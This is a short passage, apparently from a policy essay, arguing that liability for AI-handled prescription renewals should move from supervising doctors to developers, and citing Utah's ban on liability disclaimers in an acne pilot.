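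The law therefore risks putting too much responsibility on a doctor who never sees the request. They can't order the missing test, and threatening them with a lawsuit won't make the assistant ask for it. It helps that they can refuse to lend their name to a system with poor safeguards, but only the developer can change how the system handles future renewals. As doctors review fewer cases, more of the liability should move to the developer. Utah's ban on liability disclaimers for physical harm in Nolla's acne pilot is a step in this direction.
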